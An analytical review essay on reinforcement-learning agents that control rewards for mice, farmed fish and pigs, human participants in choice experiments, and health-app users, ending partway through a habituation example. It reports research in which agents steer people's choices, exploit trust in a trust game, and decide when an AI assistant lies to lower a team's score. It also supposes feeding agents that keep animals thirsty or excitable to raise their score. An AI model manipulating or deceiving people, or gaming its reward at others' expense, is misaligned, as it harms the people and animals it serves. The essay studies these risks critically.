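An animal's motivation falls as it eats or drinks. Yu and colleagues compared ten mice that lived in the automated cages with six that used them only in daily sessions of one to three hours. The six got about 1 ml of water a day and needed an average of 6,845 trials to learn to tell two tones apart. The ten drank 1.65 ml a day and needed 10,164 trials, though they took slightly fewer days because they did more trials per day. Yu and colleagues suspect that the short sessions made the six mice concentrate. These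 mice also lost weight sharply at first and stayed lighter than the others. An agent that controlled the water supply and aimed only to minimise the number of trials might learn to keep the mice thirsty.

Yu and colleagues' model of a mouse's choices includes the current sound, the previous trial and side bias, but not how much the mouse has drunk. A mouse that answers carelessly because it is no longer thirsty may therefore look as if it has forgotten the task.

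### Food delivered by a clock

Animals also learn from rewards that don't depend on what they do. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, regardless of their behaviour. Six of the eight birds developed distinct rituals. One turned counterclockwise two or three times between deliveries, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner proposed that each bird repeated what it had happened to be doing when food arrived. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and found less variety. Their pigeons mostly ended up pecking shortly before the food came, which suggests that anticipation explains much of the behaviour.

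*Optimality-based reward learning with applications to toxicology* (2024) describes scalloping, in which animals respond faster toward the end of a fixed interval between rewards. On a farm with timed meals, animals might show the same kind of excitement just before feeding, and a camera-based monitoring system might misclassify this anticipation as unusual hunger.

An agent that feeds animals when they are active makes food depend on their behavior, unlike Skinner's clock, which delivered food regardless of what the animals did. The animals may learn to be active to get food, which would change the meaning of activity as a cue.

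### How a feeder measures appetite

Feed is the largest cost of fish farming, often more than half of the total, and uneaten feed pollutes the water. *An Overview of the Research Status and Advances in Precision Feeding Technology* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three main kinds of information that automated feeders use. Water sensors measure conditions that affect appetite, such as temperature and oxygen. Cameras are used to estimate how vigorously the fish are feeding from their speed, crowding and splashing. Other image software counts uneaten pellets. One system for indoor tanks gives a test portion, checks the water surface and the leftovers, and decides whether to give another portion.

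In murky water, acoustic sensors are an alternative to cameras. *A vision-based framework for quantifying fish feeding behavior* notes that they can measure feeding without light, but cost and complicated signal processing limit their use. The paper also describes feeding intensity as a reliable proxy for appetite. That may be true of fish new to an automated feeder, but it is less certain after months in which splashing has brought them food.

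Fish can learn to operate a feeder. In *Nile tilapia and gilthead seabream dietary self-selection of alternative feeds*, fish pressed a trigger two centimetres above the water, and each press released a 0.04-gram pellet. Each tank had three feeders with different diets. Once the fish showed a clear preference, the researchers swapped the diets between feeders to check whether the fish were choosing a diet or just a particular feeder or place. They measured intake by weighing the feed left in each feeder, so pellets that were released but not eaten would still count as eaten. An agent that estimated intake from trigger presses alone would make the same error.

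Uneaten pellets are probably a safer signal for when to stop feeding than splashing, because fish that have learned to splash for food will still leave pellets when they are full. But leftovers don't show which fish ate. If a few dominant fish take most of the food and then calm down, a camera that measures the whole group's activity could end the meal before the others have had enough. Chen and colleagues note in their aquaculture review that underfeeding can make fish less uniform in size, so the spread of body weights would be a useful check on both the ration and the competition for it.

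Some systems instead predict the daily ration from past records. The evidence for the review's examples varies widely. Researchers validated one model on 127 daily records from a single pond and tested another, for crabs, on only 10 samples. A third used several years of data from multiple ponds, but its accuracy fell during disease, acclimation and large harvests. These models can also reproduce the farmer's habits. If the farmer overfed, the model will recommend too much. Its rations will then enter the next set of training data, so overfeeding could become a stable policy, in the terms of performative prediction.

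Appetite can be an unsafe guide to how much to feed an animal. *THPL* (2026), a decision-support system for farmed trout, lets water quality override visible feeding activity. Its protocol halves the ration when oxygen is mildly low and stops feeding when oxygen is critically low. These limits are fixed, so the fish can't change them by learning to look hungry.

### What the feeding trials show

The usual measure of feed use is the feed conversion ratio, the kilograms of feed needed per kilogram of weight gain. *Edge-Deployable Fish Feeding-State Quantification and Recognition via Frame-Pair Motion Encoding and EfficientFeedingNet* summarises two trials. In one, an infrared camera system reduced the ratio from 1.95 to 1.74 compared with a standard feeding table, saving 210 kg of feed per tonne of weight gain. Ammonia in the water was lower too. In the other, with young largemouth bass, an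 automated method reduced the ratio from 1.23 to 1.02. Growth rose from 2.64% to 2.86% a day, but the reported variation was 0.60 and 0.71, so the evidence for faster growth is weak unless the trial was large.

The savings in feed look substantial, but a feed conversion ratio describes a whole group, so it can improve while some fish go hungry. It also doesn't show whether the relationship between the appetite cue and actual appetite has changed by the end of the trial. Researchers could test for such a change by occasionally giving all the fish as much as they will eat and comparing their intake with the agent's estimate of their appetite.

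There appears to be no long trial of an RL-trained feeding agent on live animals. The systems that Chen and colleagues review mostly combine prediction models with rules and feedback. An RL agent would face a long delay between a meal and the resulting growth. Rewarding it for vigorous feeding would avoid the delay but create an influence incentive, since the agent could score higher by making the fish more excitable.

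### What large pig farms automate

Pig producers describe much larger systems, mostly for monitoring. *How pork giant Muyuan Group deploys AI* (Lim, 2026) reports a talk by the president of Muyuan, the world's largest pork producer. The company raises more than 80 million pigs a year and has over 3.3 million devices that record data such as body temperature, feeding and behaviour. Its models detect illness early so that farm managers can step in. The president also said that AI helps to optimise feed recipes, water and energy use, but he did not claim that it decides by itself how much each pig eats.

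Robots from Nongxin, a Chinese supplier, patrol pig stalls and send data to a platform that adjusts feeding and the pigs' environment in a closed loop, according to China Daily's *AI tech modernizes pig farm operations* (2026). The robots work on 67 farms. Veterinarians still confirm critical decisions such as giving medication, moving pigs between pens and culling. The company's public relations director says the robot has cut feed waste by 8 to 10% and that pigs reach slaughter weight five to seven days earlier. These figures lack a comparison group, so better management or healthier pigs could account for some of the improvement.

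Illness is harder to detect from feed intake when the monitoring system also controls feeding. Nongxin's system treats a three-day fall in intake as a possible sign of illness. If the same system has reduced the ration, intake will fall even in healthy pigs. If it responds to a sick pig's poor appetite by offering less, the pig may finish its food and look normal. The system would need to compare each pig's intake with its ration, and sometimes offer more than the pig is likely to eat.

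Earlier treatment can help a sick pig, and Muyuan reports lower mortality and lower antibiotic use. But Sentient Media's *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms* cites critics who worry that software for detecting animals' pain may do more to support the industry than to improve it. A system that optimises growth per kilogram of feed would give a pig more space only if crowding affected its weight.

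## Reward schedules designed to steer human choices

The agent in Yu and colleagues' cages used a model of each mouse to choose trials that would teach the mouse a task. An agent can similarly use a model of a person to steer them toward an option that is no better than the alternative. Researchers have tested this mostly in simple games of 100 choices, in which the agent decides when each option gives a reward. People were fairly easy to steer in these games, but the sessions were too short to show how people would adapt to an agent that kept steering them.

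### An agent that practises on a simulated person

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built their agents in three steps. They began with records of people doing a task without any agent interfering, and fitted a recurrent neural network to them. A recurrent network carries a summary of the past from one trial to the next. Here the summary is a short list of numbers x, which changes by a rule

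xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where a is the person's last choice, r is the reward it earned and o is what the person now sees on the screen. The network turns xₜ into a probability for each possible choice. Training adjusts it so that the choices people really made get high probabilities.

Dezfouli and colleagues then trained an RL agent against this network, which stood in for a person. The agent set the rewards, the network made a choice, and the agent scored whenever that choice suited the agent's goal. For the simplest task, the agent trained for at least 100,000 steps, far more than live volunteers could have provided.

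Finally, the researchers tested the trained agent on new people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The network now received each person's choices and rewards instead of making choices itself, and the agent used the network's numbers x as an estimate of what the person had learned so far.

### Twenty-five rewards for each button

In the first task, a person chose between two squares 100 times, seeing a smiling face if the choice had earned a cent and a sad face if it had not. Before each choice, the agent decided for each square whether choosing it would earn the cent, and it could not change that decision afterwards. The agent scored a point each time the person chose the target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 trials, so it could not reward only the target.

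The 157 people who played against the agent chose the target square 70% of the time. The two squares offered equal rewards overall, so an even split would have been expected.

The agent managed this because people saw only the outcome of the square they chose. It tended to place both squares' rewards on trials where the person would probably choose the target, and so would probably collect the target's rewards and miss the other square's. Suppose the agent places all 50 rewards, 25 for each square, on trials where the person has a 90% chance of choosing the target. On average, the person finds 22.5 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other square's. If the person chooses the target 70 times and the other square 30 times, the person finds a reward on 32% of the target choices and 8% of the others. It is then sensible to prefer the target, but the evidence is misleading because both squares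 had the same number of rewards.

Dezfouli and colleagues ran simulations to see how the agent's tactics worked over a session. The agent often began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the agent used up the other square's rewards while the person wasn't choosing it. It rewarded the target only occasionally, to save rewards for later, but did so more often for a short time if the person strayed. Some simulated people tried the other square once, found nothing and went straight back to the target. The agent put a reward on the other square immediately after each such visit, when they were least likely to choose it again.

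### Why the model of the person matters

Dezfouli and colleagues also built an agent to steer simulated learners that used Q-learning, the method that controlled the virtual fish. These learners update only the value estimate for the square they have just chosen. The agent kept them choosing the target square with only a few rewards there in the first half of the session, and it left most of the other square's rewards until late. When the researchers swapped the two agents' opponents, both agents lost most of their influence.

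| What the agent practised on | Whom it then steered | Target chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model of Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Model of Q-learners | Model of people | 58.1% |
| Model of people | Model of people | 76.4% |
| Model of people | Q-learners | 55.2% |
| Model of people | 157 people | 70% |

The swapped results come from simulations, so the 58% is an estimate of how the Q-learning agent would have done with people. But Dan and Loewenstein (2019) found the same pattern in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* when they simulated Q-learners under reward schedules fixed in advance. A schedule optimised for Q-learning led them to choose the target 64% of the time. A simple rule that put the target's rewards first and the other option's last got 55%, and a schedule optimised for a different model of choice got 53%. Someone with a detailed but wrong model would therefore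 have done slightly better with the simple rule.

A model can also predict people's choices well and still be a poor substitute for them when training an agent. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, on a task with two options whose payoffs occasionally reverse. Centaur predicted people's next choices reasonably well, but when it played the task by itself, it did not behave like them. The paper illustrates the problem with a model that repeats the last choice with a fixed probability. This model predicts people fairly well because they often repeat themselves, but an agent trained on it would learn nothing useful, because rewards don't affect the model's choices.

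Dezfouli and colleagues give a related warning about their own method. The network learns from people who faced mostly random rewards, but the agent then pushes it into situations those people rarely met. If 25 rewards fall at random among 100 trials, the chance that any particular five consecutive trials are all rewarded is less than one in a thousand. An agent that opens with a run of rewards therefore relies on the network's predictions for a situation with little training data. RL researchers call the errors in such predictions extrapolation error. It is worse than ordinary error because training the agent favours whatever tactic works best on the network, including tactics that work only because the network is wrong.

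This could explain some of the drop from 76.4% against the model to 70% against people. Dezfouli and colleagues also suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those who interacted with the agent. They kept the networks small, with no more than 10 units, to limit the problem. If the first attempt fails, they propose collecting data from people under the agent's influence, refitting the network and retraining the agent. They conjecture that this process will often converge.

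That procedure is repeated retraining, as studied in performative prediction, and it converges only if the subjects don't react too strongly to each new policy. It is more likely to converge here than on a farm, because every round can use new people, who have no memory of the previous agent.

### Mistimed signals and misplaced trust

The second task measured how well people can hold back a response. On each of 350 trials, they saw either a common "go" signal and had to press the space bar, or a rare "no-go" signal and had to do nothing. The agent could change only the order of the signals, 90% of which remained "go". It worked in an open loop, so it received no information about how a particular person was responding.

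People made an average of 11.7 errors when the agent ordered the signals and 9.5 when the order was random. The agent put more of the no-go signals toward the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes on them. It couldn't put them all there, because people would have become alert to them.

Dezfouli and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two orders. The 770 people who supplied the random-order data did the task first, and the 139 who were given the agent's order did it later. The researchers also excluded anyone in either group who made 32 or more errors. If the agent pushed some people past that limit, the true effect would be larger than the reported 2.2 errors.

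In the third task, the agent played a 10-round trust game with a person. Each round, the person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could invest any number of them with the agent. The researchers tripled the investment, and the agent returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing the game with random repayments. People generally invested more after getting a larger share back.

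One agent was trained to earn as much as possible in a game where people invested money with it and it decided how much to repay. In a test on 209 people, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round. If somebody invested very little in an early round, it might return 75% to encourage them to invest more. It earned significantly more than random repayments did.

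The other agent, which played with 155 people, aimed to make the two players' total earnings equal. It also built trust first, then made repayments roughly proportional to what the person invested. The gap between the players' earnings was smaller than with random repayments or with the selfish agent. The same method can therefore serve a more cooperative goal, although an equal split need not benefit the person. If someone invests I units, the two players have 20 + 2I between them, and an equal share is 10 + I. The person does better than by keeping the 20 units only if I is more than 10. At exactly 10, both players end the round with 20, so the agent receives the maximum reward for equality even though it has kept everything the investment produced.

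### A competition between models and intuition

In a 2019 article, Dan and Loewenstein announced a public competition to steer people's choices in the two-button task. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice ("choice engineering") would do better than psychological rules of thumb ("choice architecture"). They took the second term from the economist Richard Thaler, who uses it for arranging options to nudge people.

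The entrants had the same constraint of 100 choices and 25 rewards for each option. In the static track they fixed the whole schedule in advance, and in the dynamic track they submitted a program that could respond to each person's choices. The organisers gave them records of more than 500 people playing under random schedules, as *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)* describes. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their model of people on 484 records that Dan and Loewenstein had published. Each new participant faced one entry, and the organisers assigned more participants to the entries that were doing best.

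Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach in their task. The winning schedule used a model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), which combines several habits, such as repeating the last choice and following an apparent trend. Q-learning, by contrast, relies mainly on each option's estimated payoff. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), more than 3,000 people took part, and the CATIE schedule did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. In the 2019 simulations, a CATIE schedule had barely changed Q-learners' choices, so its success with people suggests that people are not much like Q-learners.

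That conclusion seems to apply only to the static track. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe a dynamic entry that beat every other entry in both tracks, and they designed it from intuition. People who played against it chose the target 69.8% of the time. Their comparisons imply a figure of about 65% for the best static schedule. (They count 3,521 participants in one place and 3,259 in another. The difference of 262 is exactly the number who faced their own program, so the smaller figure probably leaves those people out.)

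RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", at first rewards every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and later shortens the gaps again. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only when they return to the target. The program rewards the other option only on trials when it would also reward the target, or near the end. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the program's designers, the idea came from informal tests in which colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic.

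The same designers' intuitive schedule for the static track, which clustered the target's rewards early and hid or delayed the others, also did well. *Behind RaCaS* reports a result of about 64%, which did not differ significantly from the winner's. So the best model may have only a small advantage over the best rule of thumb, even if models did better on the whole. The dynamic track doesn't settle the matter either, because Dezfouli and colleagues' agent, which relied on a fitted model, also reached 70% but in a separate experiment with other participants.

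RaCaS probably outperformed the static schedules partly because it responded to the person. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, responding to the learner raised the result for Q-learners from 64% to 70%, a gain about as large as RaCaS's lead. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that people also value regularity for its own sake. But RaCaS changed two things at once, since people saw a pattern in the target's rewards and few rewards from the other option. Dezfouli and colleagues' agent had no rule about patterns and did equally well. Testing a version of RaCaS that gave the same number of target rewards at irregular intervals would measure the pattern's contribution. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether predictability, a feeling of control or something else attracted people.

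RaCaS cost its participants a few cents. They found about 25 rewards on average, as many as they would have found by choosing at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly found 28, and the rest found 24.6. The competition's rules limit the possible harm by requiring both options to have 25 rewards, so a person who always picks the target will collect 25. People who design reward schedules outside the laboratory don't have to make the two options equally good.

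### Do people's tendencies change?

In *Attractor Inversion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues argue that an adversarial agent changes how a person tends to respond to each outcome. This goes further than saying that the person learned from the rewards they saw, which may be enough to explain why someone picks the target 70% of the time.

The researchers fitted recurrent networks to people's choices in the two-button and go/no-go tasks. Each network had only four units, which made it simple enough for them to examine its fixed points. If a person keeps choosing the same button and never gets a reward, their preference for it changes a little each time until it settles at some level, called a fixed point. A fixed point is an attractor if nearby preferences move toward it.

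After an unrewarded choice of one button, the fixed point moved from −0.24 under ordinary rewards to +1.11 under the agent. If these numbers are log-odds of choosing that button, as the units suggest, the chance of choosing it again would settle at 75% instead of 44%, even though it gave no reward. The fixed points after a reward did not clearly change (p = 0.396). George and colleagues write in one version of the abstract that agents reshape "the entire attractor landscape" of decisions, and in another that only specific parts change. The second description fits these results better.

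The shift is plausible, but it may be ordinary learning. An agent that rewards the target choice repeatedly at first and then rewards it only occasionally teaches people that a stretch without rewards on the target will end. Psychologists have long known that behaviour persists longer after rewards stop if those rewards were intermittent. To show a deeper change, researchers would have to give people ordinary random rewards after the agent had stopped and see whether the altered tendency remained. Yu and colleagues used a check like this on their mice.

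The go/no-go result is harder to accept. The fixed point for no-go signals moved from −2.81 to +1.32, which on the same reading means that the chance of wrongly pressing the bar would settle at 79% instead of 6%. If the data come from Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment, which used the same tasks, people made only about two more errors in 350 trials. A fixed point describes behavior under endless repetition of the same signal, but no-go signals made up only a tenth of the trials. The network therefore had few long runs of them to learn from, and the large shift may be another extrapolation error.

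George and colleagues classed 36% of people as resistant to steering, and this group was close to indifferent at the start. Across all participants, the initial fixed point predicted susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86.

Such a slope can arise without any special vulnerability. Judging by its units, susceptibility seems to mean the change in a person's fixed point. If the agent brought everyone to the same final level, apart from random differences, those who started lowest would change most and the slope would be −1. Errors in measuring the starting point would also push the slope in the negative direction, because people who seem unusually low at first tend to look more average later. A better test would use a baseline from a separate session to predict how often new people choose the target.

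George and colleagues also propose an audit for apps that control rewards. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's behaviour log, calculate the fixed point for an unrewarded choice, and flag users whose fixed point had drifted outside the range found in people nobody was steering. The audit is attractive because it requires only the log, not the company's code.

The audit depends heavily on that reference group. If an app has steered everyone since they joined, its own users can't supply a normal range. People who use another app, or whose rewards were merely irregular, may differ for harmless reasons. An auditor who flagged the most extreme 5% of the normal range would also flag 50,000 of every million unsteered users. Comparing the average of a large group of users with that of a randomly chosen group on a neutral schedule would be more reliable, but the company would have to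 agree to run that schedule.

### What people could not learn in one session

Participants in the two-button experiments earned only 40 cents plus a cent for each reward, so they had little reason to explore carefully. They also had little chance to work out what was happening, because they did not know that a program was trying to steer them and never saw what the button they had not chosen would have paid. If the screen had shown both outcomes after every choice, the agent could not have hidden any rewards, and people might soon have noticed that both buttons paid equally often.

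Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, tested people who had more opportunity to learn about the agent. Each of 25 teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. In each round, the students saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and then saw the correct answer. For the first 10 rounds, the assistant was honest, and it was right 75% of the time. After that, without the students' knowledge, an RL agent decided when the assistant should lie to lower the team's score.

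One version of the agent used a simple model of trust, a probability distribution whose average is

(1 + s · successes) / (2 + s · successes + f · failures),

where s and f are the weights that a person gives to the assistant's right and wrong answers. With both weights at 1, eight right answers and two wrong ones give a trust of 75%. Five lies in a row would lower it to 53%, so the agent had to balance the damage from each lie against the influence it would lose. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer of the team's most accurate member, which made the lie harder to recognise. A second version used a neural network, which predicted the students' trust better.

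Both versions harmed the teams, but the students gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as they saw it fail. People can therefore adapt to a hostile agent within 15 rounds if they can see its mistakes, even when nobody has told them it is hostile. The agent's model accounted for this loss of trust, but not for a student who suspected the errors were deliberate and used the assistant's answers as clues to which answers were wrong.

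As far as the published results show, no participant in the two-button experiments came back for a second session. A returning player might still favour the target button, or might have become suspicious and check the other one more often. The difference matters for any agent that acts on the same person repeatedly, such as a health app that sends prompts for weeks or a commercial recommender that people use for years.

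## Health apps that learn when to prompt people

Players in the two-button games interacted with the agent for a single session, but a health app may prompt the same person several times a day for months. The person can get used to the prompts, find them annoying or delete the app. Researchers who build these apps expected this, and they use a type of trial that can measure how the effect of a prompt changes over time.

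### A coin toss before every prompt

A micro-randomised trial randomises each person every time the app could send a prompt, whereas an ordinary trial randomises each person only once, to receive the app or not. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) explains the design using HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short bouts of activity. In the first HeartSteps trial, the app could send each person a suggestion five times a day for 42 days, or 210 times in total. Each time, the software decided at random whether to send one, and a wristband counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. The effect of a suggestion is the average step count after a suggestion minus the average after no suggestion.

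Chance decides who gets a prompt at each moment, so on any given day the two groups should have similar weather, moods and experience with the app. Researchers can therefore estimate how the effect changes, for example with

effect on day d = β₀ + β₁d.

If β₁ is negative, the effect is fading. An early winter would lower the step count with and without a prompt, so it would distort the difference much less than it would distort the total.

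An effect can fade for reasons other than habituation. People may have learned to walk without being asked, or their routines may have shifted so that the prompts now come at bad times. A more specific test for habituation would compare people who happened to receive many prompts in the past week with those who happened to receive few. HeartSteps gave only a narrow range for this comparison, because with 35 moments a week and a 60% chance of a prompt at each, most weeks would have between 18 and 24 prompts.

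### How quickly HeartSteps lost its effect

*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports the first trial, which lasted six weeks and had 44 adults (later analyses of its data cover 37). On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the 253 that people otherwise took in half an hour, an increase of 14% (p = 0.06). At the start of the trial it added 167 steps, or 66%. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps on average and 271 at the start, when they more than doubled the step count. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

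The effect declined sooner than the planners had allowed for. *MRT-SS Calculator* (2016), which describes software for choosing the size of such trials, used HeartSteps as an example. It assumed that the effect would grow while people were enthusiastic and then shrink as they got used to the suggestions, and one of its scenarios put the peak around day 28. According to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), the effect in the real trial was largest at the start, and by day 29 the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the walking suggestions.

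The shape of the decline is less certain. A straight line through the initial and average effects would reach zero after about four weeks, and by week six the suggestions would be making people walk less. A steep early drop that levels off seems more plausible. *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) used the same data to examine whether the decay was linear.

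The effects of other prompts have also faded. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* describes a six-week trial with 93 students in which sending a text initially added 729 steps a day, but this increase shrank over time.

### The versions that learn

The first HeartSteps trial sent suggestions with fixed probabilities. Later versions used an RL agent. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) summarises them.

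| Version | People | Time per person | Participants | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 59 | 6 months | Cardiac patients, Seattle | 2019–2020 |
| 3 | 60 | 9 months | Cardiac patients, Seattle | 2019–2021 |
| 4 | 79 | 12 months | Overweight adults, Southern California | 2020–2022 |

The agent was a bandit that used Thompson sampling. It kept a probability distribution over how much a suggestion would help, given context such as the time of day, the weather and the person's recent activity. It sent a suggestion with a probability equal to the estimated chance that sending would help, so if that chance was 70%, it sent one about 70% of the time. This randomness lets researchers keep estimating the effect of a prompt while the agent learns.

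That randomness can also make the agent seem to have learned more than it has. *Did we personalize?* (2023) examined a HeartSteps trial with 91 users. For some of them, the agent's forecasts suggested that it had learned when that person responded best. With that many users and a randomised agent, a few such patterns will probably appear by chance, so the paper uses resampling, which reruns the algorithm many times on simulated data with nothing to learn and checks how often the same pattern appears.

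Published work on these versions deals mostly with the agent's design and gives little evidence on whether learning kept the suggestions effective for longer than random timing would have. Comparing one version with the next can't answer this, because the participants, technology and content all changed, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes. For example, the Seattle patients walked most around midday, while the Californians, who took part after the pandemic began, walked most in the morning and late afternoon.

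More recent designs give more weight to the delayed negative effects of prompts. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) simulated HeartSteps users whose engagement fell with every excess notification or survey. An agent that chose when to send surveys earned less reward at first than one that never sent any, but its reward later grew faster. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) uses data from a three-month trial in cardiac rehabilitation to prepare for a further trial. The three-month trial randomised activity suggestions twice a day, down from five times in the original, though it also sent other kinds of messages.

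Designers test these agents on simulated people first, so the results depend on whether the simulated people respond less as prompts are repeated. Xu and colleagues trained a model on step records from about 1,500 people who had received no prompts, then refined it on data from earlier HeartSteps trials. The model reproduced the timing of people's steps, and the differences between people, better than simpler simulators did, but this doesn't show that its simulated people tire of prompts as real people do.

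### A toothbrushing agent that pays for its messages

Oralytics is an app with a sensor-equipped toothbrush for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day for 70 days, an agent decides whether to send a message before the person brushes, for a total of 140 decisions per person. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, the messages offer gifts, charity donations, feedback or advice, and the app rarely repeats one. This variety might slow habituation, as rotating alarm calls seemed to do with swallows.

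Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain why an ordinary bandit would send too many messages. They assumed that a message never makes the next brushing worse, but that too many messages make people less responsive later. A bandit that considers only the next brushing would have no reason to hold back. Full RL could learn the delayed harm, but 140 noisy decisions per person seemed too few for that. So they kept the bandit and changed its reward to

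R = Q − C.

Q is the number of seconds of brushing, minus any seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. C is the cost of a message, and is zero when the agent sends none. When it does send one, C has two parts:

- ξ₁, if the person has brushed well over the past week (an average above 111 seconds) and has received messages at more than about half of the recent decisions.
- ξ₂, if the person has received messages at more than about 80% of them, however well they brushed.

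The averages cover the last 14 decisions, with about 11% of the weight on the latest and about 4% on the oldest. The threshold is lower for good brushers because they are thought to be more easily annoyed.

The designers set the thresholds for these penalties by judgement and tuned ξ₁ and ξ₂ in a simulation based on 13 people's brushing records. None of those people had received messages, so the simulated burden came from the designers' assumptions. If real users habituate faster or slower than assumed, the penalties will be wrong, and the agent can't correct them because it doesn't learn them.

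### The 2023–24 trial

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent's deployment from September 2023 to July 2024. The agent's model of when a message helps had four inputs: the time of day, the person's brushing over the past week, the share of recent decisions that led to a message, and whether the person had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday, the agent updated a single model shared by all participants, using all the data collected from them so far.

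Sources report different participant counts for the trial. The registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists a planned enrolment of 70, and 79 people enrolled. Trella and colleagues analysed 72, because an engineering fault had spoiled the data of seven. A later paper covers 69, excluding ten people whose phones had not synchronised properly.

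Trella and colleagues picked 16 situations to see what the agent had learned. For each one, they compared the agent's estimates with those from simulated trials in which messages had no effect in that situation.

| Time | Recent brushing | Recent messages | Opened app the day before | What the agent seemed to learn | Beyond chance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | Sending helps | Yes |
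| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | Sending doesn't help | Yes |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | Sending helps | No |

This pattern would fit habituation, since the clear benefit came after few recent messages. But the first two situations differ in all four inputs. The first and third differ in time of day as well as recent messages, so evenings alone could explain the contrast.

The penalty in the reward probably applied only occasionally, because in about three quarters of cases people had received messages at no more than 45% of recent decisions, which is below both thresholds in the original design. The penalty may have kept the number of messages down, or the agent may have learned that messages had little effect. Sharing one model across people made little difference in simulations based on the trial. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with a shared model and 69.4 when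 each person had a separate one.

Every morning, the system prepared a schedule of messages for the next 70 days, which the phone downloaded when the person opened the app. This kept messages coming when the server failed, as it did for 23 people in November and 24 in January. But people who stopped opening the app, who were the most likely to be losing interest, kept getting messages from an old schedule, so the agent could no longer respond to their silence. The synchronisation faults also caused some people to receive messages outside their 70 days.

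Trella and colleagues left whether the messages improved brushing to a separate analysis they had specified in advance. The agent tended to send messages when it expected them to help, such as after poor brushing, so simply comparing periods with and without messages would be misleading. Figures in the later paper imply that people brushed in 54% of the periods with a message and about 57% of those without, but the messages may not have put anyone off brushing. A fair analysis has to adjust for the probability with which the agent sent each message, which is one reason to record those probabilities.

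### Messages that came too late

That later paper, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found a simpler reason why some messages had no effect. In 47.6% of the 1,808 periods that contained both a message and a brushing, the person had brushed before the message arrived. The app used the brushing times people reported when they enrolled, but some people's routines drifted over the 70 days. A late message looks like an ignored one in the data, so a drifting routine can be mistaken for habituation.

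Part of the problem may have existed from the first day. Gullapalli and colleagues write that messages arrived at the reported brushing time, while Trella and colleagues write that they arrived up to an hour before it. If they arrived at the reported time, about half would have come after the person had brushed, even if the person had reported their usual time accurately, because people brush a little before their usual time about as often as after it.

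Gullapalli and colleagues propose a model that predicts each person's next brushing time and updates after each observation. It schedules the message at μ − ασ, where μ is the predicted time, σ is the uncertainty and α sets how cautious the schedule is. Irregular brushers therefore get messages further ahead of their predicted time. On the old trial's data, brushing followed within three hours of the scheduled time in 52% of cases, up from 43% with the reported times. For people with very irregular routines, the method sometimes did worse.

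The researchers are now using this method in a second trial, whose main outcome is the change in brushing over 19 weeks. Decentrialz's copy of the registry entry, *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, lists 230 participants and an end date of September 2027, so there is no final result yet. Veeva's copy describes RL that adjusts the timing, frequency and content of the prompts. According to Gullapalli and colleagues, however, the system learns the timing but sends each message with a fixed probability of one half.

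The July 2026 paper includes early results from 20 people who had finished by 20 April. They brushed within three hours after the adaptive time in 59% of cases, compared with 49% for the times they had reported. This comparison favours the adaptive method because messages were sent only at the adaptive times, and some of the brushing counted as a success may have been partly caused by the message. Comparing the two times only in periods without a message would reduce this bias, and there are plenty of these periods because messages are sent with a fixed probability. Better timing also doesn't show that people brush more.

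### When a daily prompt is too many

A small example shows how an agent can send too many prompts even though every one of them helps. Let a prompt's effect be 1 − h, where h is the person's level of habituation. Each day h shrinks to 0.8 of its value, and a prompt adds 0.15 to the next day's level:

h′ = 0.8h + 0.15 after a prompt, and h′ = 0.8h after a day without one.

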